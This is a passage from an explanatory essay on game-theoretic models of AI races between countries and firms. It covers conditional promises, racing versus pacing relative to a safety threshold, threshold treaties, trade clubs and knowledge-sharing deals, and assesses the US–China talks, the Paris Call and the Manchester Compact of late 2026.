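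Suppose again that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a cautious country beats an accelerating one 30% of the time. With a shared cost *c* of 1, this was a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries stay cautious, each can expect 7. A country that breaks its promise can expect 7.2 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, it can expect only 6, because its rival then accelerates too. It stands to gain 0.2 or lose 1, so it does better by breaking the promise only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 83%.

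With these payoffs, the threat works whenever *c* is greater than 1.2 times the chance of AGI arriving in a round. The last column of the table shows how many rounds of acceleration it would take to deter a breach if both countries then returned to caution.

| *c* | Permanent acceleration deters a breach if the chance of AGI per round is below | Rounds of acceleration needed if that chance is 10% |
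|---|---|---|
| **1** | 83% | 1 |
| **0.5** | 42% | 2 |
| **0.2** | 17% | 8 |

A grim trigger may prevent a slide, but it can't reverse one, because it commits both countries to racing forever after the first breach. A shorter punishment lets them stop racing later and reduces the harm from mistakes. If *c* is 1 and the chance of AGI is 10% per round, each country loses 1 from a false alarm under a grim trigger, but only 0.1 if the punishment lasts one round.

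The threat gets weaker as AGI comes closer. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and both countries know that the chance of AGI will jump from 10% to 50% per round on a certain date. No threat can keep them cautious after that date, so in the last round before it they have no future caution to lose, and they accelerate then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows the date, the promise may work for longer.

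These figures leave out the ordinary benefits of AI progress before AGI arrives. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the chance of AGI is 10% per round. Suppose also that a country earns 1 in each round when both are cautious and 1.2 when it accelerates alone. If each also earns 1 when both accelerate, keeping the promise is worth 16 and breaking it 15.3. If each earns 1.1 when both accelerate, breaking the promise is worth about 16.1, so the grim trigger no longer sustains caution. Abraham and colleagues conclude that caution is easy to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any one round, provided that countries gain more of these benefits when both are cautious than when both accelerate. That condition is doubtful because faster developers usually have better products to sell, unless their haste causes accidents that put customers off.

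The model also gives a benefit in ten rounds' time the same weight as one today, whereas governments that face elections tend to give later benefits less weight. The threat to accelerate must also be one that a government would carry out. In RAND's game it would, because accelerating is always the best reply to an accelerating rival. In a game of chicken, a government that carried out the threat would lose more from the added danger than it gained, so its rival could ignore the threat.

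### Racing ahead of safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed of development from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A *safety threshold*, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, and the risk may increase with the firm's distance from the threshold.

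A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. *Pacing* means keeping capability level with the advancing safety threshold. If both firms race instead, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the risk of disaster is below this value, racing is the only equilibrium. When the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both possible.

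The table uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, as in one of the paper's examples. For simplicity, it assumes that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Rate of disaster per unit of time | Equilibrium if progress is visible at once | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | Racing | None |
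| **0.6** | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| **0.9** | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| **1.2** | Pacing | Any |

At a risk of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each get 0.400 relative to their initial profits if they pace together and 0.345 if they race. But neither firm can get the better result alone. If its rival races throughout, a firm that starts slightly ahead gets 0.340 by waiting for the rival to catch up before racing, and 0.345 by racing at once.

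In the pacing equilibrium, if one firm moves ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader waits, and then both pace. This works only if they haven't gone too far beyond the threshold, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause. With a risk of 0.9, two level firms will wait for safety to catch up only if the chance of disaster during the wait is below about 11%. Above that, both race permanently, so in this model a slide can be reversed only in its early stages.

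Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm gains little from racing when safety is advancing almost as fast as it could. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so a risk of 0.4 moves from the racing region to the pacing region. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater patience also favours pacing.

### Progress that rivals can't see

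AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races too. As a result, pacing can survive only a short delay in detection when the risk is moderate. The longest delay it can survive is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a firm that cheats has more to fear from the disaster itself. With any delay at all, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, however high the risk.

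Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. Governments have a related problem. They can see when another country repeals a law, but they may not learn for months that it has stopped enforcing one or that its laboratories have unreleased models. A promise to keep certain laws is therefore easy to check, but a government could honour it while its developers raced.

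The paper models firms that maximise profits, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments should find pacing easier in one respect, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting harm to society as well would make restraint easier to support. But states can keep military programmes secret for a long time, and would probably be slower than companies to let in outside evaluators.

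### What gets harder with three or more countries

Abraham and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work, and Fudenberg and Koh also model only two. With more countries, a government can't loosen its rules to punish one of the others without hurting the rest. For example, countries A, B and C in the simple model of strictness each have a slope of 0.5. A has cut its strictness from 0.6 to 0.2 because its new government cares less about safety rules, while B and C are still at 0.6. C now drops to zero to punish A.

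| Country | Payoff before C's punishment | Payoff after it |
|---|---|---|
| **A, which loosened first** | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| **B, which kept its rules** | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| **C, which punishes** | 0.12 | 0 |

B loses three times as much as A, because lax rules abroad do more competitive damage to a country with strict rules at home. C loses four times as much. Threatening to abandon rules also does little to deter a government that no longer values its own. The threat wouldn't have deterred A, because A would have had a payoff of −0.06 if it had kept its old rules.

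Even when punishment could work, B and C would each prefer that the other do it. Meanwhile, a fourth country that made no promise could enjoy the safety that the others' restraint provides and attract their companies.

A breach also becomes harder to attribute as more countries develop advanced AI. With only two, a government that knows it didn't cause an incident can guess who did, but with five there are four suspects. False alarms become more common too. Suppose each country has a 5% chance per year of wrongly appearing to break its promise. With two countries, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% per year, so a grim trigger would end their cooperation after about ten years on average. With five countries, the chance is about 23%, and cooperation would last between four and five years on average.

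These problems are a reason to retaliate with penalties that fall on one country, such as cutting off its access to chips or markets, rather than by loosening safety rules.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

A country can avoid being the only one with strict rules by signing a treaty that takes effect only when enough others have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, could not take effect until at least 55 countries had joined, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

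Suppose there are seven AI powers. A country that adopts strict rules loses 3.5, but each of the seven, including itself, gains 1. No country would adopt the rules alone, because its net loss would be 2.5. The table shows what happens if several of them sign a treaty.

| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | −0.5 | 3 |
| **4** | 0.5 | 4 |
| **5** | 1.5 | 5 |
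| **6** | 2.5 | 6 |
| **7** | 3.5 | No outsiders |

If all seven countries have joined, any one of them could raise its payoff from 3.5 to 6 by leaving, as long as the other six kept their rules. A clause that ended the treaty as soon as anyone left would remove this temptation, because the country that left would get nothing. But the remaining six would each get 2.5 by keeping the treaty, so they would want to rewrite the clause, and a government thinking of leaving could expect them to. With four members, the threat to end the treaty is credible because the other three would lose by keeping it.

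Environmental economists have studied this problem for decades. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of treaties that no outside authority can enforce. One solves jointly for which countries sign, what they agree to and what the others do. The other is a repeated game in which countries can't rely on punishments they would later agree to cancel. In both models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

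Far fewer countries matter for the most capable AI models than for the climate, which is an advantage for conditional promises on AI. But which countries join matters more than how many. A treaty on frontier models that took effect with any four members could leave out both the United States and China. A better condition would name those two countries or require members to together control a certain share of the world's computing power.

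### Clubs with trade benefits

A *club* gives its members something that outsiders don't get. In the example of seven AI powers, all seven would stay in the treaty if membership also brought a trade benefit worth more than 2.5. For AI, the benefit could be easier access to chips, data centres or other members' markets. A club can also exclude a single country that breaks the rules, so the others don't have to loosen their own rules in response.

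In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do this, but Barrett warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A government that blocks chip sales to another country also hurts its own chipmakers, so it may not carry out the threat. Countries outside the club may see the restrictions as protectionism, especially if the club's members already lead the industry.

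Barrett recommends breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements. This approach suits AI rules too, because they cover such different risks. Governments could agree to share reports of serious incidents without first settling how fast companies may develop new models. But they might sign only the easy agreements. Linking the agreements could make this less likely, for instance by requiring countries to join the harder ones to benefit from the easier ones.

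### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also offer technology to a laggard that agrees to give up the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a deal between two states. Both build up knowledge through research, which is costly and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, the knowledge leads to a transformative AI system that benefits the state that builds it and harms the other.

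Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and each state goes back to pursuing its own interests. If the deal holds, the leader is certain to build transformative AI first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

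The deal can fail if the gap between leader and laggard is too small or too large. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it would rather stop sharing. A more dangerous race can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader was unwilling to share at any gap.

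A leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the gap would grow, and once the laggard was too far behind to threaten anyone, the leader might stop paying. A laggard that foresees this has no reason to accept. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race. Sometimes the deal can work even if the leader can't detect secret research, particularly when transformative AI is far off or accidents are very costly.

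The historical precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. Other causes, such as the protection of allies, also helped keep the number low. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

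Such a bargain would be harder to make for AI. A nuclear power station is different from a bomb, but the same AI model can write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack. American policy is also moving in the opposite direction, with restrictions on chips and a crackdown on distillation. If China believes it can close a three-month gap, it has little reason to accept second place. Safety knowledge is the most realistic thing to share, because it reduces the risk to both countries without adding much to the laggard's capabilities.

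### The talks and declarations of late 2026

Governments launched several efforts to agree on AI safety in late 2026. None is yet a conditional promise like those in the models, because none specifies how much restraint each country owes the others or when a country may stop restraining itself.

| Initiative | Who is bound? | What can others check? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China talks** | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | No published commitments to check | No stated penalty |
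| **Paris Call** | The governments and companies that signed, but only politically | Published test results, disclosures and incident reports | No stated penalty |
| **Manchester Compact** | Nobody yet | Developers' handling of risks, if countries agree to independent checks | Not yet proposed |

The US–China talks involve the two countries whose restraint matters most. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. No written statement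 released after the talks contained that agreement.

Without a written agreement, neither government can show that the other has broken its word. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. This may be the most useful step. If an AI system from one country causes damage in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, which might prevent a false alarm from setting off a race.

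The first signatories agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the most important countries are missing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and invites more to join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but lists only nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

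Signatory developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. These channels could help expose hidden progress, since employees often know about a model long before the public does. But developers promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no common risk limits.

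The Paris Call would also do little to stop deregulation. Its signatories promise to comply with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government that weakened its own standards could still claim to be keeping its promise, as long as it considered the new standards rigorous.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could bring in more of the countries that matter, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU, to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact: people can control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays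 out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A wide membership would reduce free-riding, but the G20 works by consensus, so any member could insist on weaker terms.

The proposal for independent checks addresses the central problem, but experts may not be able to provide the assurance it calls for. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had run every required test without knowing whether the tests were good enough. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can always see where the safety threshold is, but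 governments that disagree about where it is could each claim to be pacing while accusing the others of racing.
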